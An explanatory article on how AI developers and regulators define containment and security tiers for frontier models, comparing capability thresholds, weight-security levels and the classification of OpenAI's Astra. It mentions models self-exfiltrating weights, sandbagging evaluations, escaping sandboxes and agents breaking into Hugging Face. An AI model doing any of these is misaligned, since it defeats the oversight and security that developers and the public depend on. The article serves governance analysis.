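# How containment tiers for frontier AI models are defined across laboratories and jurisdictions

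## What a containment tier is

A containment tier is one level in a graded scheme for securing and controlling advanced AI models. It pairs a condition, usually that a model can do something dangerous, with measures to prevent theft of the model and unauthorized actions by it. Companies have published such schemes since September 2023, and rules in the European Union and California now refer to them. "Containment tier" is not a settled term in law or in the industry. The schemes go by other names, have no common scale, and do not all grade the same thing.

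The schemes apply to frontier models, which usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, so the boundary moves whenever a stronger model appears. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The report describes frontier models simply as "state-of-the-art AI models". The policies it compares are frontier safety frameworks, in which developers publish their thresholds of danger and the measures tied to them.

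Above all, a developer has to contain the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the files that store them can run the model on other hardware, where the developer can't monitor it, and can train it further for their own purposes.

Containment means the measures that keep anyone from taking a model's weights and keep the running model inside its permitted environment. Developers protect the weights from hackers, spies and disgruntled employees with information security, such as encryption and tight control over who can access which machines. Once a model is running and has tools, such as a browser or a command line, developers also need isolation, meaning technical limits on its tools, the host computer and the network, to restrict what it can reach. A developer can do one well and the other badly. For example, a model can do damage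 outside its environment even if its weights are never stolen. Self-exfiltration involves both problems, because a running model copies its own weights to a machine outside the developer's control.

In writing on AI emergencies, "containment" tends to mean containing a running model. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, for example, warns that containment measures may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

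Deployment safeguards, by contrast, limit what users can get out of a model. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, classifiers that screen prompts and answers, and vetted access for sensitive uses. They work only while people reach the model through a service the developer controls. Anthropic (2023) estimated in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that further training could almost certainly remove a model's refusals for less than 1% of the model's original training cost. A model whose weights are poorly guarded is therefore not contained, even if it refuses harmful requests reliably.

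### How "containment" became "security"

The graded use of the word starts with that policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic modelled its levels, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. It noted that the top biosafety levels deal with organisms that exist, whereas the higher ASLs would deal with systems that nobody had yet built. So Anthropic defined ASL-2, for its models at the time, and ASL-3, for the next step up, and promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model.

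Each level had a column of containment measures and a column of deployment measures, divided by the source of the risk. Deployment risks came from active use of a model, while containment risks came "from merely possessing a powerful AI model". Anthropic's examples of containment risks were a malicious actor who steals a model and uses it to produce weapons of mass destruction, and a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use". Anthropic had to have containment measures ready before it trained a model or continued training it, and deployment measures ready before anyone used the model, including its own staff.

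The measures themselves, however, hardly address escape. Anthropic judged that an ASL-3 model would be unlikely to survive on its own in the world, or to get past even simple security meant to stop it from stealing its own weights. The ASL-3 containment measures therefore dealt mostly with theft. They included secure storage of the weights, need-to-know access to training techniques, and tests for early signs of ASL-4. Anthropic also committed to monitoring internal logs for unexpected attempts by AI systems to act in the real world, which was the closest it came to watching the running model, but it listed this under deployment measures. An early guess at ASL-4 included a model that could replicate itself and avoid shutdown, but the company thought it was too soon to define containment measures for that level with any confidence.

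Thirteen months later, the word "containment" had gone from the scheme. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, replaced the containment measures with "Security Standards", which protect models "from unauthorized access, theft, or compromise by malicious actors". The attackers that the ASL-3 standard had to stop were all human, ranging from hacktivists to the company's own employees. Early signs of autonomous replication, which had been enough to require ASL-3 in 2023, became a checkpoint that prompted further testing. Anthropic's changelog has eleven entries on the most notable changes in that version, but none covers the switch from containment to security. A 2024 commentary, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, did note that the old policy had addressed self-exfiltration as well as theft, while the new one was "just about security". It correctly adds that the old policy had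 not really dealt with escape at ASL-3 either. Anthropic therefore gave up few actual measures, but it removed the part of the scheme where measures against escape would later have gone.

The two revisions of 2025 kept the security standard but narrowed it. In May, Anthropic removed all sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security must stop; previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. One of the reasons given in the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that, for models that can automate AI research, the danger generally lies in sabotage by the AI systems inside the company and does not depend on theft. This is odd in light of the history, because a risk from the running model became a reason to require less protection of the weights. For that risk, the 2024 text had anticipated a written case about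 whether models pursue misaligned goals, but no containment standard.

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. In version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026, the ASLs survive only as names for the protections that existing models already have. Anthropic found lists of controls "overly rigid" for future capabilities, so the policy now describes the kind of argument a developer should make about the risk and which actors it should cover. The policy again includes measures against a misbehaving model, under a different heading. Its recommendations to the industry for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings include internal compartmentalisation and monitoring or restricting what AI systems do inside the company. An appendix on competitors calls for "a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained", which applies the term to the risk and no longer to the model.

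The 2023 sense is still in use elsewhere. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates developers' risk management, scores frameworks partly on how they treat risk. It divides the possible treatments into containment measures, deployment measures and "assurance processes", which supply positive evidence of safety where the other two fall short. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) defines containment measures as information security controls that prevent theft of the model or self-exfiltration. This definition is wider than Anthropic's security standard because it includes exfiltration by the model itself. It is still narrower than containment in the full sense because it excludes a model that misuses a tool without exfiltrating anything. METR's comparison groups what the policies have in common under nine headings, which include weight security and deployment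 mitigations but not isolation of a running model.

### The five parts of a tier

*Responsible Scaling*, by Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, describes such schemes as generally setting progressively more stringent responses for progressively higher levels of risk. On that description, a tier has two parts, a condition and a response. But a tier that anyone can apply has five necessary parts, even if its text doesn't state them.

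In a hypothetical example, a company places a model in Tier 2 if, with its refusal training removed, it can break into an ordinary corporate network without human help. The weights of a Tier 2 model must sit on machines that no employee can open alone, and the running model may reach the internet only through a gateway that blocks all but a few listed addresses. The company keeps the model switched off until an outside team has tried to steal the weights and to get the model past the gateway, and has reported that it failed at both.

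The thing classified is the model without its refusals, which is what a thief would end up with, rather than the product customers see. The trigger is a capability threshold, the ability to break into a network. The required measures are the locked machines and the gateway, one for each job of containment. The evidence for the trigger is the test results on the model's hacking ability, and the evidence for the measures is the outside team's report. The consequence of missing measures is that nobody runs the model.

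Anthropic's ASL-3 had all five parts in both of its early versions, and most of them changed between the two.

| Part | ASL-3 in version 1.0 (2023) | ASL-3 in version 2.0 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Thing classified | A model at any stage of training, whatever its safety training | A model, tested without safety training that could hide its abilities |
| Trigger | A substantially higher risk of deliberate catastrophe, or 50% success on a set of self-replication tasks | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or a set degree of automation in AI research |
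| Required measures against theft | Non-state attackers unlikely to succeed; states able to succeed only at significant expense | High protection against most attackers; state programmes that specifically target the company are out of scope |
| Evidence | Tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) and every three months | A Capability Report and a Safeguards Report, on which the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide |
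| Consequence if measures are missing | A pause in training until they are in place | Interim measures of equal assurance; failing those, deletion of the weights |

The label in the first row was ambiguous for a while. In 2023 "ASL-3" could mean either a set of safeguards or a model that needed them. From version 2.0 on it meant only the safeguards, so that Anthropic could require the ASL-3 security standard for one capability without the ASL-3 deployment standard. Version 1.0 had also specified operational and technical safeguards in some detail, whereas version 2.0 stated the result that the safeguards must achieve and the criteria for showing it. This change made compliance harder to check but left room to change the controls as attackers improve.

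How a company treats evidence matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. In 2024 Anthropic committed to treating a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. A second company could adopt the same threshold and safeguards but leave doubtful models in the lower tier, and end up with far fewer models under strict protection.

Developers often leave a tier's consequence open. METR found commitments on weight security in eleven of the twelve policies it compared, and conditions for halting development in eight. According to Stelling and colleagues, most developers attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to significant actions like a pause in development. Such a tier still has a consequence in practice, but nobody outside the company can know it beforehand because it is decided at the time.

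Some tier names refer to the capabilities that trigger safeguards, and others refer to the safeguards themselves. As METR recorded them in December 2025, OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" and Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels" are capability thresholds. Microsoft grades a model's capabilities as low, medium, high or critical risk. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI define "systemic risk tiers" for each systemic risk they identify. These tiers are also based on what the model can do, and at least one must be above the model's present level. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe their thresholds, which "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses "frontier mitigations" for protective measures on frontier models in general. Since 2024, Anthropic's ASLs have also referred to measures.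 Equating OpenAI's "High" with ASL-3 therefore matches a capability threshold with a set of safeguards. To compare them, one must also know which safeguards "High" requires and which models need ASL-3.

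## What places a model in a tier

A developer can place a model in a tier by the computing power used to train it, by what it can do, or by an estimate of the harm it might cause. Most developers use capability. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies it compared. A threshold's wording determines which models a company has to contain, and companies that watch for the same danger have worded their thresholds quite differently.

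### Compute, capability and estimated risk

A compute threshold is a set number of floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs to train a model. Developers can calculate a model's total before training begins, so compute gives the earliest warning of the three. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* describes compute as fairly easy to measure but an imperfect proxy, because more compute doesn't always mean more risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than earlier methods needed. Models below a fixed threshold can therefore become more dangerous as methods improve. Lawmakers still use compute to decide which models a rule covers, and Anthropic used it in 2023 to decide when to test a model again, but in both cases it only identifies models that need a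 closer look.

A capability threshold describes something a model can do or help a person do, and the developer tests whether the model has reached it. These tests can easily underestimate what the model can do. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound because people keep finding ways to get better performance from a model after its release. It also lists "sandbagging", where a model performs worse in a test than in real use, as a problem that needs more research. A capability threshold can overstate the danger too. A model may explain every step of making a pathogen to someone who has no laboratory and can't buy the materials, so the Frontier Model Forum warns that information alone may not be enough to create a biological threat.

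A risk threshold sets a limit on the harm itself, usually as a combination of its likelihood and severity. It is the most direct measure of what people care about, but also the hardest trigger to apply. Nuclear engineers can estimate risk from records of how often components have failed, but AI developers have no such record of catastrophes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) reports that developers often rely on expert consultation when they quantify risk at all.

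If a company reserves its top tier for models that add more than one expected death a year, a model's placement depends on a probability that nobody has the data to settle. One analyst might think that a model adds a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people. That is ten expected deaths a year, which puts the model in the top tier. A colleague who has seen the same test results might put the chance at 1 in 100,000, or 0.1 expected deaths a year, which puts it in a lower tier.

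Definitions of severe harm also vary. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The British government's National Risk Register, which the Frontier Model Forum cites for comparison, classes an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage. A cyber attack that cost £50 billion and killed nobody would therefore be catastrophic under the British register but not severe under OpenAI's definition.

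The Forum adds an outcome-based threshold, which falls between a capability threshold and a risk threshold. The developer describes a scenario, such as a non-expert making a biological weapon, and assesses how much the model would contribute to it. This keeps the test close to real harm without requiring an estimate of how likely that harm is, but the test depends on the developer choosing the right scenarios.

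### The thresholds in force

OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability, each with two thresholds: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its capabilities significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical if they create a meaningful risk of a new kind of route to severe harm with no ready precedent. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards for a High model before deployment, and for a Critical model during development too. OpenAI dropped its "low" and "medium" levels because they had played no part in its decisions.

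These definitions date from 15 April 2025, and OpenAI does not appear to have replaced them as of 4 December 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it "will evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the rewrite was already under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 version when it classified a new model. At the end of September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was "working on a framework" for the safety documentation it now wants before large training runs. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research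 to internal use and again before release. OpenAI has therefore changed its practice without changing its published thresholds. A separate Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules, kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

Google DeepMind sets its Critical Capability Levels by identifying the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then defining each level as the minimum capabilities a model would need to do so. The levels cover misuse, machine learning research and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Version 3.0 of its policy was the latest when METR compared the policies in December 2025.

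Anthropic has since changed its thresholds. Version 2.2 of its policy had CBRN-3 and CBRN-4, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. CB-1 and CB-2 have replaced them, and CB-2 covers novel chemical or biological weapons. METR's and the Forum's comparisons both set the older pair beside other companies' thresholds, so the older wording is best for comparing Anthropic with its competitors at the time.

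Microsoft grades each tracked capability separately on a four-level scale. Meta bases its tiers on outcomes, specifically how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a scenario that could end in catastrophe. Amazon sets a single "Critical Capability Threshold" for each type of risk. xAI relies more on numerical scores on standard tests, although its policy only lists thresholds that the company "may utilize". A score is less open to interpretation than a phrase like "meaningful uplift", but someone still has to show that it corresponds to a real danger.

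### Biological and chemical weapons, phrase by phrase

The differences are clearest for biological and chemical weapons, where most of these companies have written detailed thresholds. The wording below comes from OpenAI's current framework and, for the other companies, from the versions that METR and the Forum recorded in 2025.

| Threshold | Who gets help | Compared with what | To do what | Before or after safeguards |
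|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Before |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model runs the equipment itself | Not stated | Develop a highly dangerous new threat; or, for the model alone, complete the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat | Before |
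| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | People with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Before |
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 (superseded) | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Online resources of 2023 | Create or obtain a weapon, and deploy it | Before |
| Microsoft, High | An expert, or someone with a scientific education | Tools and information now available, including open-weight models | Develop and deliver a novel threat (the expert) or a known one (the other) | Before |
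| Microsoft, Critical | An expert, or a low-skilled person | The same | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat (the expert), or develop and deliver a known one (the other) | Before |
| Amazon | A non-expert | Other publicly available research or tools | Reliably produce and deploy a weapon | Before |
| Meta, first outcome | Small cells with low or moderate skill | Existing tools, including other frontier models | Succeed at complex chemical and biological work | In the planned form of release |

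The companies broadly agree that a model becomes dangerous when it helps people who aren't experts, but they define those people differently. A biology graduate who has never worked with dangerous pathogens fits OpenAI's definition of a novice, while Microsoft would class her as medium-skilled. A model that gives her meaningful help in making and delivering a known weapon is High at both companies. A model that gives the same help to somebody with no scientific training is Critical at Microsoft but may still be only High at OpenAI, where a Critical model must either help an expert develop a new kind of threat or do the work without people.

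Google DeepMind's threshold defines actors by their resources, so its wording excludes a well-funded but unskilled group that OpenAI's would include. Anthropic's CBRN-3 avoided this gap by assuming that attackers had funding and up to a year to work. CBRN-4 covered moderately resourced state programmes with their own expert teams.

A model's help counts only if people couldn't have got it elsewhere, so its tier depends partly on the baseline used for comparison. OpenAI compares the model with the tools of 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. Anthropic used the online resources of 2023. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon use whatever is available at the time, which for Microsoft and Meta includes other AI models.

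A company that measures each model against a moving baseline, such as its previous model, can miss a steady rise in danger. Suppose a novice has a 5% chance of making a certain weapon without AI, three successive models raise this to 10%, 15% and 20%, and the company regards a rise of ten percentage points as significant. The second model crosses the threshold if the baseline stays at 5%, but no model crosses it if each is compared with the one before, because each adds only five points. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". It also says fixed baselines could hold back careful developers while others release similar models with weaker safeguards. A fixed baseline still seems better as a trigger for containment, because the added risk from a stolen model would still count even when competitors' models can do the same things.

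OpenAI's threshold stays tied to 2021, but the company may relax the safeguards it requires if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm the release and determine that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Two models in the same OpenAI tier could therefore have different safeguards.

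Thresholds differ in what a person must be able to do. OpenAI's High threshold requires the novice to create a threat. Anthropic and Amazon also required deployment of the threat, which is often difficult. Amazon adds that the person must succeed "reliably", and Meta looks for people who can carry out laboratory protocols "consistently", so one lucky success wouldn't count.

Google DeepMind's wording has shifted the furthest. According to the Frontier Model Forum, its threshold as of May 2025 referred to a substantial increase in someone's ability to cause a mass casualty event. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework refers instead to additional expected harm, which depends on how many people would try to cause such an event, how often they would succeed and how many people would die. Testing the model can't measure any of these. In practice, the threshold is now partly an estimate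 of risk, although Google DeepMind still calls it a capability level.

A model's tier can depend on whether the developer assesses it before or after applying safeguards. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, and Google DeepMind defines its levels by what could happen "absent mitigation measures". This is the right approach for containment, because someone who steals a model can train it to stop refusing. Microsoft also assesses capability before it chooses safeguards, but its Low level includes a model that "does not respond" to questions about weapons. Read literally, this would let a capable model that has learned to refuse count as Low.

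Meta's grade depends partly on how it plans to release the model, so the same model could receive one grade as an online service and another as weights that anyone can download. This makes sense for deciding whether to release a model, but it helps little in deciding how well Meta should guard the weights in the meantime.

### Cyber attack and automated AI research

OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds describe what a model can do, without specifying who gets help. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human involvement. It is also Critical if it can devise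 and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets, given only a general goal.

Under this wording, a model's tier therefore depends on how well defended the targets are and how little a human has to do. The wording doesn't mention a baseline year or an amount of damage. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, uses abstract and far broader wording. Its policy calls for strict measures when a model's capabilities "could facilitate cybersecurity threats", a condition that much weaker models could meet.

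Cyber capability also matters for containment in a way that biological knowledge doesn't, because a model that is good at breaking into systems may be able to escape the one it runs on. OpenAI warns that a model able to get past sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. It therefore requires protection against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability.

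OpenAI rates a model High for AI research if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The early indicator for Critical is an AI agent that does research better than humans. The late indicator is a generational improvement, such as the step from the company's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that such an improvement took about twenty weeks in 2024.

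The late indicator applies only after the speed-up has continued for several months. By then the company would have produced several generations of models under the lower tier. An early warning would have to come from the other indicator, a superhuman research agent, but OpenAI gives no test for what makes an agent superhuman. Another company couldn't easily use these thresholds, because its researchers would have started from a different level of productivity.

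Not every company has a threshold for models that can automate AI research. METR lists this risk among those covered by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta's framework covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, so the ability to automate AI research wouldn't move a Meta model into a higher tier.

### "Cannot rule out": the classification of Astra

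Under OpenAI's framework, a classification normally starts with automated tests. The company decides beforehand which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group weighs the scores along with the reliability of the tests and any other evidence it has. It can then decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper investigation.

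On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for GPT-6 Astra, a model it had not yet released, because the model had done so well in internal tests. OpenAI published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* noted that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical.

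In precautionary classification, a developer applies some or all of a tier's measures because it can't show that the model falls below the threshold. This differs from a finding, which requires evidence that the model has reached the threshold. Anthropic's 2024 policy made the precautionary approach a general rule. OpenAI's framework has a looser basis for it, providing for extra safeguards on models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical and for work on safeguards to begin once a model seems likely to cross a threshold.

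OpenAI acted on the doubt immediately by pausing internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. On 18 August it explained that it was applying its strictest safeguards because Astra "may have" Critical capability. In the same announcement, OpenAI said monitoring had become compulsory for reinforcement learning (training by reward) and for evaluations with tools on all models "of Sol capability or higher". This is a different kind of trigger, because it compares models with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity. The published framework has no Sol level, so outsiders can't tell what makes another model as capable as Sol.

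OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported the finding on 1 September, by which time the company had more evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra discovered two zero-days and used them in an attack. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account.

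These results are strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software. They are less conclusive about whether it meets the threshold's requirement of "many", since the published examples involve browser software and one operating system. OpenAI based its conclusion on the whole investigation, as its framework allows, so even a formal finding includes a judgement about how far a few demonstrations generalise.

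The difference between the two announcements also affects what OpenAI has to do. If a model reaches Critical, the April 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework doesn't specify that standard, and OpenAI expected to update the text before any model reached Critical. While Astra was only possibly Critical, OpenAI could treat the halt as not yet required. It had paused some training for two weeks after its agents, which didn't include Astra, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls, and on 28 August, four days before it announced the finding, it restarted its largest training run.

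When OpenAI announced the finding, it said the safeguards had to cover two dangers, malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model, and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. It released Astra two days later, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeated the Critical classification. OpenAI set out these requirements when it already had the model they would apply to, and the framework still doesn't contain them, though the company could argue that its announcements in August and September supplied the missing standard. A reader of the published framework could have predicted Astra's tier from the test results, but not the conditions for continuing to train it.

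### What the Frontier Model Forum settles and leaves open

The Frontier Model Forum has tried to fit the companies' thresholds into a common scheme. Its members in June 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its taxonomy applies two kinds of threshold in sequence. An "enabling capability threshold" marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the developer released the model without further safeguards. An "acceptable training or deployment threshold" then determines whether the developer can safely train or release the model with the safeguards in place. Astra crossed the first kind of threshold when OpenAI found it Critical, and OpenAI judged in the same announcement that Astra met the conditions for release.

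OpenAI's High and Critical, Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels and Amazon's Critical Capability Thresholds all belong to the first kind. The Frontier Model Forum puts Meta's moderate, high and critical levels in the second, because they depend on how Meta plans to release the model. Meta and OpenAI therefore both use the name "Critical" but assign it on different bases, apart from any difference in the capabilities involved.

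The Forum also concluded that the companies' biological thresholds are versions of the same test, which is whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The companies fully agree only that it is important to measure help to low-skilled people. Several have thresholds for help to experts, but the Forum doesn't present these as a shared standard.

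Two members of the Frontier Model Forum could follow its taxonomy exactly and still put the same model in different tiers, because each company has to decide what "significantly" means. The Forum acknowledges that this is subjective and makes comparison between companies harder. It also doesn't specify which baseline to use or what combination of evidence is enough to show that a model has crossed the threshold. It recommends several kinds of test because a single one is unlikely to be conclusive, but doesn't say how to weigh conflicting results. The Forum thinks the public, not just developers, should have a say in how much risk is acceptable once safeguards are in place.

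OpenAI has since proposed a more uniform measure. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wants developers to compare models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. Raising the base of the logarithm to that average gives the perplexity. For both measures, lower values mean better predictions. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69.

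OpenAI measured a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki associates scores below 0.8 with the arrival of transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and expects further ones between 0.68 and 0.7. He suggests that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. On 30 November OpenAI went further and called for developers to prove that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026).

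Perplexity would replace disputed adjectives with a number, but it has some of the same weaknesses as compute. Pachocki himself points out that it doesn't translate directly into performance on particular tasks, and that a model can become more capable by reasoning at length before it answers, without its perplexity changing. Developers also use different training data and test sets. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, so other companies can't place their models on the same scale unless they agree on a shared test set.

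## Protecting model weights from theft

A thief who copies a model's weights can bypass every deployment safeguard, because the classifiers and monitoring run on the developer's servers and further training can remove the model's refusals. The developer can't patch the copy or switch it off, and the thief can pass it on to anyone.

Stealing access to a model is much less serious than stealing its weights, because the developer can cut off access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, in 2026 a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. They used it on models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, which was exposed for about two weeks without the classifiers that block biological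 requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. If the contractors had copied the weights, they could have kept using the model after the route was closed.

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS that draws on 21 experts, describes model weights as unusually defensible because they run to terabytes. Nobody can memorise them, and they are hard to send out unnoticed. A developer can gain time to notice a theft in progress by capping outgoing traffic. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to leave a data centre at one gigabit per second, but more than nine days at ten megabits per second.

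### RAND's five security levels

Most discussions of weight security use a scale that the research organisation RAND published in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024). The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a developer and estimates which kinds of attacker could use each one. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop. The sums in the table are what the attacker spends on a single operation.

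| Level | Strongest attacker it should withstand | Rough size of the attack | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 | Ordinary good practice, such as multi-factor login and prompt software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Encrypted storage and access only for staff who need it |
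| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee | A few central copies, hardened interfaces and a programme against insider threats |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their standard operations | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated weights, encryption during use and heavily guarded data centres |
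| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Fully isolated networks, physical limits on outgoing data and purpose-built hardware |

The attacker's budget grows tenfold from SL1 to SL2 and from SL3 to SL4, but a hundredfold from SL2 to SL3 and from SL4 to SL5. A company that says it is "between SL2 and SL3" could therefore mean that it can stop a $20,000 attack or a $900,000 one.

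The scale covers only the weights, but a rival could also learn how the developer trained the model and then build its own. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapts the scale to research ideas. It lists 44 methods of attack and defines five "insight security levels" matched to the same range of attackers. Ideas are harder to guard than weights because they sit in code, documents and people's heads, and a short conversation can give some of them away.

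### Attempts to specify SL5

In 2024, RAND described SL5 as "currently not possible" and expected it to need help from the national security community. Several groups have since tried to turn it into something engineers could build. The largest is the SL5 Task Force, which has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI laboratories, data centre operators and chip providers. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group's standard is to cover cyber, physical, insider and supply chain security.

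The first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) appeared in May 2026. It keeps RAND's definition of the attacker, an institution with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, but requires only that the security "could plausibly thwart" such an attacker, which is a modest claim for the top of a scale. The standard is also meant to preserve researchers' productivity, since a laboratory that can't work under SL5 won't adopt it.

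RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities that operators can build today with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them through data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. It also uses formal methods to prove mathematically that components behave as specified.

This contradicts the 2024 judgement less directly than it seems to. The new facilities only run already-trained models, and RAND recommends them for national security and emergency response. Training is harder to isolate because researchers constantly change the code, inspect the weights and move large amounts of data. A developer could therefore run a model at SL5 after training it at a much lower level, which would leave the weights easier to steal during training.

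### How the laboratories attach security to their thresholds

Anthropic intended its ASL-2 security standard to stop most opportunistic attackers, which puts it near RAND's SL2. In 2024 Anthropic dropped a commitment to protect ASL-2 models against distillation, in which an attacker trains a new model on an existing model's answers. It reasoned that ASL-2 models had not yet reached dangerous thresholds.

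ASL-3 covers a much longer list of attackers. In Anthropic's version 2.2, from May 2025, the list includes hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, ordinary employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes states that specifically target the company, and about ten non-state groups with state-level backing that can develop attacks from unknown software flaws.

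The exclusion of sophisticated insiders, which Anthropic widened in that version, is broader than its name suggests. The policy defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has continuing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access, regardless of technical skill. The standard therefore covers theft by an employee with no route to the weights, but not by one who could request access. RAND's SL3 includes insiders, so ASL-3 falls short of SL3 on this point, although it matches SL3 on criminal groups.

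Anthropic defended the exclusion partly by saying that its biological scenarios involve large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought these people were more likely to get such a model through a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests, than through theft. On this view, a few employees who might be able to steal the weights add little to the risk. This is reasonable if a thief keeps the weights private, but a single leak onto the internet would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model.

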